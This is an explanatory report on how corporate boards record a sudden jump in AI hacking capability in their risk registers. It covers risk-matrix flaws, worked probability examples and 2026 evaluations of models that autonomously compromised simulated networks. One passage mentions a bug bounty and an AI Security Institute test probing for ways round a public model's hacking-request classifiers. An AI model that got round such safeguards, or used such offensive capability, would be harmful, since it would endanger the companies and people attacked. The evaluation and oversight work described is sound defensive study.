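# How Corporate Boards Handle Unlikely Jumps in AI Capability in Their Risk Registers

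## What a risk register records and why an AI capability jump is hard to enter in it

A risk register is a company's list of the risks it faces, each with an owner, a rating, the controls in place and a review date. Managers compile it, usually by merging shorter lists from divisions and departments. The board uses a condensed version to decide which risks deserve money and attention. Most ratings combine how likely an event is with how much harm it would do.

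That format works well for fires, lawsuits and failed suppliers, which happen often enough to count, but poorly for a capability jump, a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger or earlier than the recent trend implied. A board may reasonably think a jump unlikely in any given year, but a single jump could help criminals with break-ins, fraud and impersonation all at once. One such jump, in AI hacking ability, became public in April 2026.

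### What the board does and what management does

The International Organization for Standardization's general guideline *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, makes top management accountable for managing risk and "oversight bodies" (in a company, the board) accountable for overseeing it. Oversight means understanding the company's risks, making sure the systems for handling them work, and seeing that information about them reaches the right people.

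The other well-known framework comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint venture of five American accounting and finance associations. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) gives management overall responsibility for risk. The board reviews, challenges and concurs with management's proposals on strategy and on risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the company will accept.

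Enterprise risk management means managing all of a company's risks together instead of department by department. COSO sets out twenty principles under five headings: governance and culture; strategy and objective-setting; performance; review and revision; and information, communication and reporting. ISO describes a shorter cycle in which a company sets its criteria, identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks, and treats the ones it cannot accept, monitoring and recording throughout. An ISO committee is reviewing a draft third edition of *Risk management* that will replace the 2018 text.

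Neither framework treats risk management as just keeping a list, and COSO says enterprise risk management is "more than a risk listing". Under one of its principles, companies should identify and assess changes that may substantially affect their strategy, and an AI capability jump fits that description fairly well. If the rest of the process works, such a change should appear in the register.

The rest of the process is often underdeveloped. AICPA & CIMA's *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (2026) reports a survey of 331 senior executives and board-level leaders, run by the accountants' body and North Carolina State University in the second quarter of 2026. Only 30% called their risk oversight mature or robust, and 29% had formally stated a risk appetite as part of strategic planning. Respondents were describing their own organizations, so the reality is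 probably no better. The 2026 edition of the *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight*, from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) in the United States, reports that AI is a routine agenda item for 62% of public company boards, more than double the 2023 figure, but that few boards have taken steps to assess AI risks.

### The fields of a row

The US standards agency NIST publishes a template for cybersecurity risk registers, which companies can adapt to other risks. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) lists the template's twelve fields. The table groups them and shows the difficulty a capability jump creates in each.

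| Field | What it holds | Difficulty with a capability jump |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A scenario: the threat, the weakness, the assets hit, the harm | A jump causes harm in many scenarios and is not itself a harm |
| Category | The theme under which rows are grouped | Cybersecurity, fraud, suppliers and competition could all claim it |
| Likelihood | The chance that the scenario occurs | There is little history to count from |
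| Impact | The consequences if it occurs | These depend on which other risks the jump worsens |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | It carries over the uncertainty in both |
| Response type, cost and description | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid, with a price and a plan | The company can prepare for a jump but cannot prevent one |
| Owner | The person accountable | No executive controls the pace of AI progress |
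| Identifier, priority, status | A number, a rank and the current state | A low rank may keep the row out of the board's sight |

An AI capability jump is hard to enter in a risk register's description field, even before anyone assigns numbers to it. Quinn and colleagues give "I'm worried about floods" as an example of a risk that nobody can analyse. Their improved version runs from cause to effect: a hurricane causes a storm surge, which floods the data centre and damages critical file servers, and the interruption costs revenue. "AI might suddenly get much better" has the same problem as the first flood example. A usable entry would name who gains the new ability, which of the company's systems they could now break into, and what stops working as a result.

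A second problem with writing it that way is that the same opening clause fits many rows. ISO notes that an event can itself be a source of risk, and a capability jump is best understood as that kind of event. It would worsen the risks of intrusion, payment fraud and a key supplier's failure together, though each has its own row. Quinn and colleagues recommend considering combinations of risks, and suggest that if one row covers a website outage and another covers a help-desk outage, a third may have to cover both at once. Few registers could hold every combination that a jump might set off.

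ISO defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, whether judged or measured, and whether expressed in words or numbers. Impact is the effect on the company's objectives, in money where possible. Exposure is likelihood multiplied by impact. Many companies do the multiplication on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood bands against impact bands. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, scores safety risks on a five-by-five grid, where a "rare" event with "very high" impact gets 5 out of a possible 25. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* says that in the oil and gas industry, the operating company, its contractors and others usually make the estimates in a joint meeting, and people often call the results the register. As the title suggests, risk matrices also have flaws.

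Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for existing controls. COSO contrasts it with inherent risk, the risk a company would face if management did nothing. Companies judge residual risk against their risk appetite, which managers translate into narrower tolerances. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite is that email should be available for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is that no interruption should exceed five minutes in core hours.

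A jump in attackers' abilities raises a company's residual risk even if every patch and password rule from the last review is still in place, because those controls now stop fewer attacks. A register that managers update mainly when something changes inside the company will miss this increase.

The time horizon also affects how large a risk looks. Quinn and colleagues advise using one time frame for every likelihood so that rows can be compared, and the usual choice is a year. Their sample loss curve shows an invented organisation with a roughly 38% chance of losing $5 million or more each year. A year suits budgets, but it makes slow-building or occasional dangers look small. An event with a 10% chance in each year has about a 41% chance of happening at least once in five years, if the odds stay constant and the years are independent. Companies do sometimes look further ahead. NC State University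 and the consultancy Protiviti ask directors and executives worldwide about risks in 2026–2028 and again about risks a decade ahead, and 1,540 people answered the latest round. That survey collects opinions, though, not ratings from company registers. In the AICPA & CIMA survey, only 22% said that their risk process explicitly gets leaders thinking five to ten years ahead. Many of the directors who answered NACD's *2026 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) thought that management's risk reports could offer more forward-looking insight.

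Low ratings can also keep a risk off the register. Quinn and colleagues accept that a company may set a minimum exposure for inclusion, since many risks are too small to list. This is sensible, but a jump that management rates as rare, with an impact that nobody can estimate precisely, could fall below the minimum without any director having discussed it.

### Two questions inside one likelihood score

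A capability jump is progress beyond what the existing trend implied. If AI systems keep improving at the same pace, even a fast one, a well-kept register can allow for that by raising the intrusion estimate a little at each review. Whoever writes the entry therefore has to state which trend they mean and as of what date, and reset both after a jump, because the old trend no longer fits.

Suppose that a company has done this, and has a clear scenario in which a jump leads to a serious loss. The form still has one box for likelihood, and two questions go into it. How probable is the jump? And how probable is a serious loss if the jump happens? The elementary rule for combining them is:

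P(loss) = P(jump) × P(loss given jump) + P(no jump) × P(loss given no jump)

The second half of the sum is there because companies suffer serious losses in ordinary years too.

An older NIST guide, SP 800-30, also splits likelihood in two, building its "overall likelihood" from the chance that somebody attacks and the chance that the attack does harm. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* explains this with the example of an attack meant to knock a website offline. That split is useful for a single attack, but it doesn't separate out the chance of a jump in AI hacking ability. Such a jump could raise both numbers by drawing in more attackers and helping more of them succeed, so it needs its own term before the other two.

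Keeping likelihood and impact separate matters because different people can judge them. The chance of a jump is a forecast about AI research, and a company's security staff have no special insight into it. They do know a good deal about how their systems would fare against much better attackers, since that depends on old software, backups and how quickly they can apply fixes. Almost any logistics firm or retailer can also spend money to reduce the loss from a jump, but none can make the jump itself less likely. If both are combined in a single score, a director cannot tell whether a "low" rating means that the jump is improbable or that the company would withstand it.

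The likelihood estimate is also uncertain. ISO says that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining techniques. Quinn and colleagues warn that biases could push an estimate either way. Overconfidence makes people underestimate the likelihood of a threat, while availability bias makes them focus on what they have recently read about, which may well be AI in the months after a well-publicised release.

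A company can keep its separate estimates of likelihood and impact after multiplying them. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) treats the register as a summary at a single point in time and puts the fuller analysis in a "risk detail record" behind each row, where the separate estimates could go. Directors might never see them, though, because boards mostly look at the summary.

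### An invented logistics company

A worked example makes the arithmetic concrete. Take an invented logistics company, with invented figures throughout. Its security team expects 0.04 serious intrusions a year as things stand, or one every 25 years, with existing controls counted. After a jump in AI hacking ability it would expect 0.16 a year, or about one every six years. It puts the chance of a jump in the coming year at 10%. The blended frequency is then:

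0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.052

The possibility of a jump raises the company's expected number of intrusions by 30%, from 0.04 to 0.052, even though the team thinks a jump has only a 10% chance of happening.

A second invented company considers a jump 40% likely but expects only 0.07 intrusions a year after one. Its blended figure is 0.4 × 0.07 + 0.6 × 0.04, which is also 0.052, so the two firms would enter the same likelihood in their registers. Yet a jump would quadruple the first firm's expected intrusions and less than double the second's, so it would be strange if their boards prepared in the same way.

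The calculation assumes that the jump comes at the start of the year, so the higher rate applies for all twelve months. If the jump came halfway through, the blended frequency would be 0.046. The calculation also treats small frequencies as probabilities. If intrusions arrive independently at a steady rate, a frequency of 0.16 a year means about a 14.8% chance of at least one, and the blended chance is 5.0% instead of 5.2%. Neither difference is large compared with the uncertainty in the 10%.

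Half of all intrusions would cost the first company less than $30 million (the median), and one in twenty would cost it more than $200 million (the 95th percentile). A lognormal curve, on which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, fits both points and has the long right-hand tail one would expect of such losses. Its spread parameter is ln(200/30) ÷ 1.645, or about 1.15, and its mean is 30 × e^(1.15²/2), or about $58 million. The mean is nearly twice the median because a few enormous losses pull it up. This example uses the same curve with or without a jump, so a jump makes intrusions more frequent but not more costly.

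### Five ways to handle the entry

A board has five broad ways to handle a possible jump in AI capability, whether or not it has figures to work from. Scoring places the jump, or the loss that might follow, in a likelihood band and an impact band on a risk matrix. Loss modelling, which practitioners call cyber risk quantification, estimates a range for how often losses would occur and how much money they would cost. In scenario planning, the board assumes the jump has happened and considers whether the company could withstand it, without giving the jump a probability. Under the trigger approach, the board agrees beforehand on observable events or measurements that will require it or management to act or review. The fifth approach treats the jump as ordinary cyber risk, without a separate entry in the register, and relies on the controls the company needs anyway.

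## The AI hacking jump of April 2026 and how boards responded

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. It was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker and so without a fix, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

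Many of these flaws were old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of the flaws, and worked out how to exploit many of them, without human steering.

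These are Anthropic's statements about its own product, but outsiders could check some of them. Maintainers had already fixed the three flaws above. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known in April.

Anthropic gave the model to a restricted group for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. The group included eleven launch partners, among them Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so a few very large companies knew about the jump before any other company's board could have. An ordinary retailer or logistics firm was not in the group, and would benefit only after the partners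 fixed software it used and it installed the fixes.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A company that rated its patching as adequate in 2025 did so when it had far fewer fixes to apply.

### What the AI Security Institute measured

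The best evidence from outside Anthropic comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. It gave Mythos Preview two kinds of test.

A capture-the-flag challenge tests a particular skill in isolation by having a model break into a deliberately vulnerable target and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

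The second kind of test, a cyber range, is a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

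AISI then received a later version, or checkpoint, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, the later one would still get six or more of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. But the Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that notable jumps do not always need a new model release. Boards that watch only for product launches could therefore miss them.

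The ranges are easier to attack than real networks. The model starts inside the network, faces no active defenders or defensive software, and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. For a risk register, this is evidence of how far an intruder would get in a poorly defended company after gaining a foothold, which is one part of the likelihood estimate. It is much less useful to a company with good monitoring.

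AISI also found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded its earlier trend, so the event counts as a capability jump rather than just fast progress.

### Who could use such models by December 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon showed the same ability, finishing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the first version of Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how OpenAI was also vetting security researchers and organisations to decide who could use its most capable hacking models. One of these models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, appears beside Mythos Preview in an AISI chart reproduced in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

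On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. A week later it released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, uses separate AI systems called classifiers to detect requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 runs without those safeguards and at first went only to Glasswing partners. Nobody found a universal way round Fable 5's safeguards in more than 1,000 hours of an outside bug bounty, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing every such bypass is probably impossible.

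The public release, with the hacking abilities blocked, came 63 days after the first announcement. A board that reviews its risk register every March would have held its next review nine months after that release.

Three days after the release the US government, citing national security, put export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The episode belongs in a company's risk register under suppliers as much as under hacking, because any firm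 that had started to rely on these models for its defence lost them for nearly three weeks with no notice.

Defenders gained wider access through the rest of the year. From 21 August, Anthropic's business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, though they could not direct the model themselves (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). On 6 October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access, including to the newer Mythos 5.1, for which security professionals can apply. By late November, companies could also buy security services that run on Claude Mythos from KPMG's US firm (Umesh, *KPMG taps Anthropic's Claude Mythos to power cybersecurity services*, 2026).

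Attackers can avoid vetting if they can download a comparable open-weight model. They can run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between these models and the best closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. One long attempt at a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models it matched.

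If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI said that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jump. Anthropic forecast in June that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. A board meeting in December 2026 should probably plan as though criminals already have this ability or will have it within a few months.

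### What governments and regulators asked of boards

On 15 April, eight days after the announcement, the UK's technology secretary and security minister warned business leaders in an open letter that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously needed rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They told companies to plan for rapid increases in that ability over the next year. They said boards that had not recently discussed cyber risk should do so at their next meeting and regularly afterwards, and should not simply delegate the subject to the IT team. They also asked companies to rehearse their response to a serious incident, get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme covering basic protections, and sign up for a free warning service.

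They also said the government recommends the same measures against traditional attacks. In effect, this is the fifth approach, treating the jump as ordinary cyber risk. A company whose register already had a well-kept row for intrusions would find no instruction in the letter to add another or change the rating.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, and the Australian Institute of Company Directors issued guidance that went further. They warned that wider access to these abilities "may rapidly invalidate organisations' current risk tolerance". The practical steps are mostly familiar, such as patching, replacing old systems and limiting who has access to what. But the guidance also gives directors questions to ask management that bear directly on the register. What assumptions underlie the current risk assessments, and how might frontier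 AI invalidate them? Is the company putting off fixing any weaknesses because it thinks their exposure or severity is low? Could it still detect and respond to attacks that took hours instead of days?

The question about low severity matters most for a register. Frontier models can chain several minor flaws into a major break-in, as Mythos Preview did in the Linux kernel. A company that registers only risks above a minimum exposure could follow its own rule correctly, leave out each of those flaws, and never see the combination.

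The European Central Bank directed eurozone banks to submit plans by 31 October explaining how they would deal with the heightened threat from new AI models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. Neither the British letter nor the Australian guidance requires a reply. The same article covers a letter to the G20's finance ministers from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Bailey wanted financial firms to prepare for simultaneous failures at several institutions or at a shared technology supplier, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on machines with nothing installed.

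### What boards had recorded before April

Risk registers are internal documents, so outsiders have to use public filings to learn what boards had written down. The most useful study of these filings is by the accounting firm EY, which sells audit and advisory services to companies like those it studied. The study covers the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. Niemann, who leads EY's audit committee forum, summarised the 2025 results on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. The article gives percentages without the number of filings behind them, but the study covers at most 100 companies, so each percentage point represents about one company.

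| What companies disclosed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk as part of the board's risk oversight | 16% | 48% |
| AI in descriptions of directors' qualifications | 26% | 44% |
| AI oversight assigned to a board committee | 11% | about 40% |
| AI as a separate risk factor in the annual report | 14% | 36% |

These are large changes for a single year, and they came before the April jump, but they show much less about whether anyone had anticipated it. Niemann notes that the disclosures vary widely in depth, and that some companies mention AI only as one of many risks that the board oversees. Companies that said more tended to write about their own AI strategy, development and use, whereas the risk that rose in April came from other people's AI systems. The new risk factors did include cybersecurity threats, along with regulation, reputation and operational disruption, but Niemann's list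 of topics does not include a sudden rise in what AI can do.

Filings are unlikely to show a changed rating, because risk factors in a US annual report do not normally include a likelihood or impact score. A company could quadruple its internal estimate of intrusions, as the first logistics firm in the earlier example would after a jump, and its filing might stay much the same.

The cybersecurity figures are somewhat more reassuring. In the same study, 58% of companies said they ran simulations or tabletop exercises, up from 3% in 2019, and 99% mentioned some kind of response plan. Those preparations are useful against a faster attacker even if the company did not foresee one. But the figures measure what companies tell investors, and an exercise that assumes an attack lasting several days would be of limited help against one that takes hours.

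### What advisers told directors after April

On 27 May NACD, the American directors' association, published *What Mythos-Class Capabilities Mean for the Boardroom*, an article by a director and a security consultant (McManus and Pollard, 2026). They argued that the subject deserved the full board's attention, not only a committee's, because it touches insurance, disclosure, budgets and executive accountability. They advised testing existing practices against a faster threat and warned against "emergency reinvention".

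They gave boards ten questions for management. Four are about flaws:

- how much old code the company depends on, and how it is re-examining that code
- how its patching speed compares with the pace of AI-assisted attackers
- how it is coping with the larger number of discoveries
- how it will build AI flaw-finding into its own software development

Two more questions cover whether the firm and its vendors take part in coalitions such as Project Glasswing, and how the firm is reassessing its suppliers. Three cover the aftermath: gaps in cyber insurance, the directors' own liability and disclosure plans, and communication with regulators and customers. The last is about the skills, staff and budget that all this needs. These are good questions about the jump that had just happened, but none covers what the company would do about another one.

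McManus and Pollard also revised the worst case that a continuity plan should cover. Traditionally, this is a targeted attack by a skilled, well-funded adversary. They add a flaw in widely used software that attackers discover and exploit at scale before any vendor in the supply chain has patched it, and they say companies should explicitly test their continuity plans against that event. The scenario is specific enough to go straight into a register's description field, since it has a cause, a route into the company and a reason why the usual control fails. Criminals did much the same in 2023 with a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. AI could change how often such attacks happen, but the article includes no estimate of that.

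McManus and Pollard write in the article that Mythos "is not a hacking tool" but a system for discovering vulnerabilities. This could mislead a director, because AISI had by then watched it take over a simulated network from start to finish when told to. Pollard is a partner at Control Risks, a consultancy that advises companies on digital risk and gives the directors' association financial support, though the association says the views are the authors' own. These ties don't make the advice to spend more on security wrong, but the authors have no strong commercial reason to recommend doing less.

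Other advisers also disagree about whether the news was mainly good for defenders. In *What Corporate Boards Need to Know and Do About Anthropic's Mythos*, Zukis and Webb say that the model "does not change risk but exposes what was already there". The flaws existed before anyone found them, but the model does change risk as a register measures it, because the chance of a loss depends on how many people can find and use those flaws. Zukis and Webb do accept that the defenders' advantage is temporary. They recommend that boards make sure management maps newly discovered weaknesses to business value, review whether repairs can keep up with discoveries, and look beyond patching to long-term resilience.

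They also object to overseeing cyber risk as a routine extension of financial controls, which often happens when an audit committee has the job. In Niemann's study, 78% of the Fortune 100 gave cybersecurity to the audit committee.

### Signs of what boards did

There is less evidence of how boards responded than advice on how they should. Tapestry Networks, a firm that convenes discussion groups for directors, gathered directors and executives from companies around the world to discuss the new models. Its *AI, Mythos, and the cybersecurity inflection point* (2026) reports their view that the response had to be organisational as well as technical, and that little time remained before adversaries had the same abilities. The summary does not include the number of participants or whether any of their companies changed a risk rating. People who accept an invitation to discuss Mythos are also likely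 to be more worried about it than the average director.

In November, KPMG's US chief executive, Tim Walsh, described a similar change. *Boardroom AI talks turn from job cuts to cyber threats* (Revell, 2026) reports his account that executives' conversations about AI now centre on business transformation and cyber risks, while fears about the workforce fade. Walsh cited Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The headlines attribute the change to boardrooms, but Walsh was talking about conversations with chief executives, and a board can hear a lot about a risk without re-rating it. His account is also one person's impression rather than a survey finding. KPMG's Mythos-based security services were in the news a week later, so the firm stood to gain from the concern he described.

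KPMG also surveyed 2,131 senior leaders in 20 countries. *KPMG survey finds AI shift to governance & security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that organisations expanding their use of AI are paying more attention to governance, security and financial oversight. The respondents were not specifically directors, and the survey is mostly about how companies control their own AI projects. The AICPA & CIMA survey ran just as news about Mythos was spreading, but it asked about risk oversight in general.

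## Scoring the jump by likelihood and impact

A company that rates everything else in its register on a risk matrix will probably score a jump the same way, unless a director objects.

### Why companies use the grid

A group can place a whole list of risks on a matrix in a single workshop, and the argument over where a risk belongs is sometimes more useful than the rating, according to Talbot (2017) in *What's right with risk matrices?*. Two directors who both call an AI capability jump a low risk, but for different reasons, discover that they disagree when each has to rate its likelihood and impact separately.

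A risk matrix also shows different kinds of risk on one page. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes guidance from the UK's National Health Service that calls for one simple matrix to handle clinical, safety, financial and reputational risks and give consistent results whichever profession uses it. A company can put a jump in AI hacking ability beside a lawsuit and a warehouse fire without first converting all three into money. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool that helps managers decide which risks to deal with first and which to leave for now.

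The grid also needs no data, which matters because there are so few past jumps to count. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) reports that people often defend the grid as the only option when numbers are "scarce or nonexistent". Wall disagrees and would rather have the experts who would fill in the grid help build a quantitative model. A team that picks a band has already made a rough guess at a number, so the grid only saves it the work of writing that number down.

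Talbot concedes that the likelihood-impact grid leaves out the timeframe and can hide volatility, since some risks barely change for years while others worsen almost overnight. Some companies therefore add a velocity score, which rates how fast a risk would hit the company once it began. An AI capability jump would have a high velocity score. Talbot prefers to show volatility by the shape of a risk's symbol and confidence in the rating by its size, without changing the risk's position on the grid.

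That seems safer than multiplying a third score into the other two. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that multiplies in an extra score for how easily people can detect a fault. A good detection score can sharply cut a fault's priority without making the fault any less harmful.

Another fix is for management to keep a separate list of emerging risks that it describes but does not score. Directors then still see the risk of a jump even if its rating would fall below the register's minimum exposure. But a risk on this list may have no owner, budget or review date, and the company has to assign these deliberately or the risk will stay on the list without anyone acting on it.

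The most useful repair is to replace words such as "unlikely" with numeric bands.

### The logistics company on a five-band scale

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) gives the likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of dangers to the country, as under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Each boundary is about five times the one below it. The government uses the bands for reasonable worst-case scenarios such as floods. This section uses them as annual bands for the two invented logistics companies, which both face 0.04 serious intrusions a year now and 0.052 once they allow for a possible jump.

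| What the company scores | First company | Second company | Band for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions as things stand | 4% | 4% | Three |
| Intrusions, allowing for a possible jump | 5.2% | 5.2% | Four |
| Intrusions once a jump has happened | 16% | 7% | Four |
| Separate row: a jump and then an intrusion | 1.6% | 2.8% | Three |
| Separate row: no jump, but an intrusion | 3.6% | 2.4% | Three |

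Allowing for a possible jump moves the first company's row from band three to band four. If the jump then happens, the company's expected intrusions rise from 5.2% to 16%, but the row stays in band four. Directors who watch the grid for movement would see no change in the year of the jump, though they would have seen one in an earlier year when nothing had happened.

Suppose the risk manager splits the row in two to make the jump visible. The 10% chance of a jump times 16% gives 1.6%, and the 90% chance of no jump times 4% gives 3.6%. Both fall in band three. The company's total risk is still 5.2%, but neither row shows it. ISO's guidance on the technique, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, warns that users cannot add ratings, so no number of low risks makes a medium one.

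The second company gets the same band in every line of the table, although a jump would affect it much less.

The move to band four is also fragile. The first company's blended figure passes 5% only if the chance of a jump is above about 8.3%. An estimate of 9% moves the row up while 8% leaves it in band three, though nobody can forecast AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. The row also stays in band three if the team assumes that the jump would come halfway through the year, which makes the blended figure 4.6%.

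### What Cox proved

These problems can arise with other bands too. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, examines the mathematics of the grid, and its abstract lists several limitations that apply to matrices in general.

Range compression gives very different risks the same rating. If both axes use fivefold bands, two risks in the same cell can differ nearly 25-fold in expected loss (likelihood multiplied by impact). The compression is worse in an open-ended top band. JPT describes an oil-industry scale on which any loss above $20 million is "catastrophic". BP's losses from the Macondo blowout, on the scale of $50 billion, would get the same score as a loss just over $20 million.

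The grid can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the first logistics company's fourth impact band runs from $20 million to $100 million. An intrusion has a 4% chance this year and would cost $58 million on average, an expected loss of about $2.3 million. A strike at the main depot has a 6% chance and would cost $25 million, an expected loss of $1.5 million. Both are in impact band four, but the strike is in likelihood band four and the intrusion is in band three. Multiplying the band numbers gives the strike 16 and the intrusion 12, so the strike ranks higher on the board's list.

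Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses a grid from an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the small spills would be rated negligible in severity, so the weekly leak would rank as the higher risk even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

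Careful design cannot remove every reversal, because combinations of likelihood and impact with the same expected loss form a curve that slopes down across the grid, while the edges of the cells run only straight up or straight across. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on a project management blog, explains the proofs in plain terms.

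A theorem by Cox bears directly on unlikely jumps. It applies to grids that meet three modest conditions. Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one, a steady rise in both likelihood and impact must pass through an intermediate colour between green and red, and equal risks must share a colour, at least at the extremes. In any grid that meets these conditions, every cell in the lowest likelihood row is green, whatever the impact, and the row above has no red cells.

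On a grid whose colours track expected loss, a jump that the board rates "rare" comes out green, however much damage it would do. This is because the lowest likelihood band runs down to zero, and even a huge loss multiplied by a small enough chance is small. A company might colour the corner for rare, high-impact risks amber so that directors look at it. That could be sensible, but the colours would then no longer track expected loss.

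Cox's harshest finding is that a risk grid can do worse than a coin toss at ranking risks whose likelihood falls as their impact rises. Vatanpour and colleagues describe the example, a grid with two bands on each axis in which likelihood equals a constant minus impact. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5, and the constant is 0.75. A risk with an impact of 0.6 then has a likelihood of 0.15. The grid rates it medium because its impact is high, but the product of the two is only 0.09. A risk with an impact of 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.35 and is rated low, though its product is 0.14. Every medium risk on this line has a smaller product than every low one, so a manager who relied on the ratings would get all of those comparisons wrong.

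In company registers, the most damaging events tend to be the least likely, because managers work hardest to make those events rare. An AI capability jump that is unlikely and harmful in many ways at once also fits this pattern.

It is less clear how often the problem does harm in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested for it using Canadian figures for 1987–1996 on the risk of catching each of twelve infections from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (rank correlation −0.81), but the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher colour categories, although the low category held risks that differed a thousandfold. The matrix rated a smaller risk above a larger one only when the team added hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. They judged the practical scope of the problem to be limited in this case, and advised using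 matrix results to inform decisions but not to determine them.

Cox's most quoted figure is that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly selected pairs of hazards. The abstract gives this figure as an example, and it depends on how the pairs are selected. The usual assumption, which Eight to Late states, is that likelihood and impact are independent and each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

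On a two-by-two grid, the colours show for certain which of two risks is larger only when one is red and the other green. If risks were spread evenly over the grid, the chance of that would be 2 × ¼ × ¼, or 12.5%. The same calculation gives about 12% for the only three-by-three colouring that meets Cox's conditions and 22% for the four-by-four. But no company's risks are spread evenly, and in real registers they tend to bunch. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, cites a study of IT projects by the consultant Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of the scores were 3 or 4. Bunching like that would produce more ties.

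### Rankings that depend on the design

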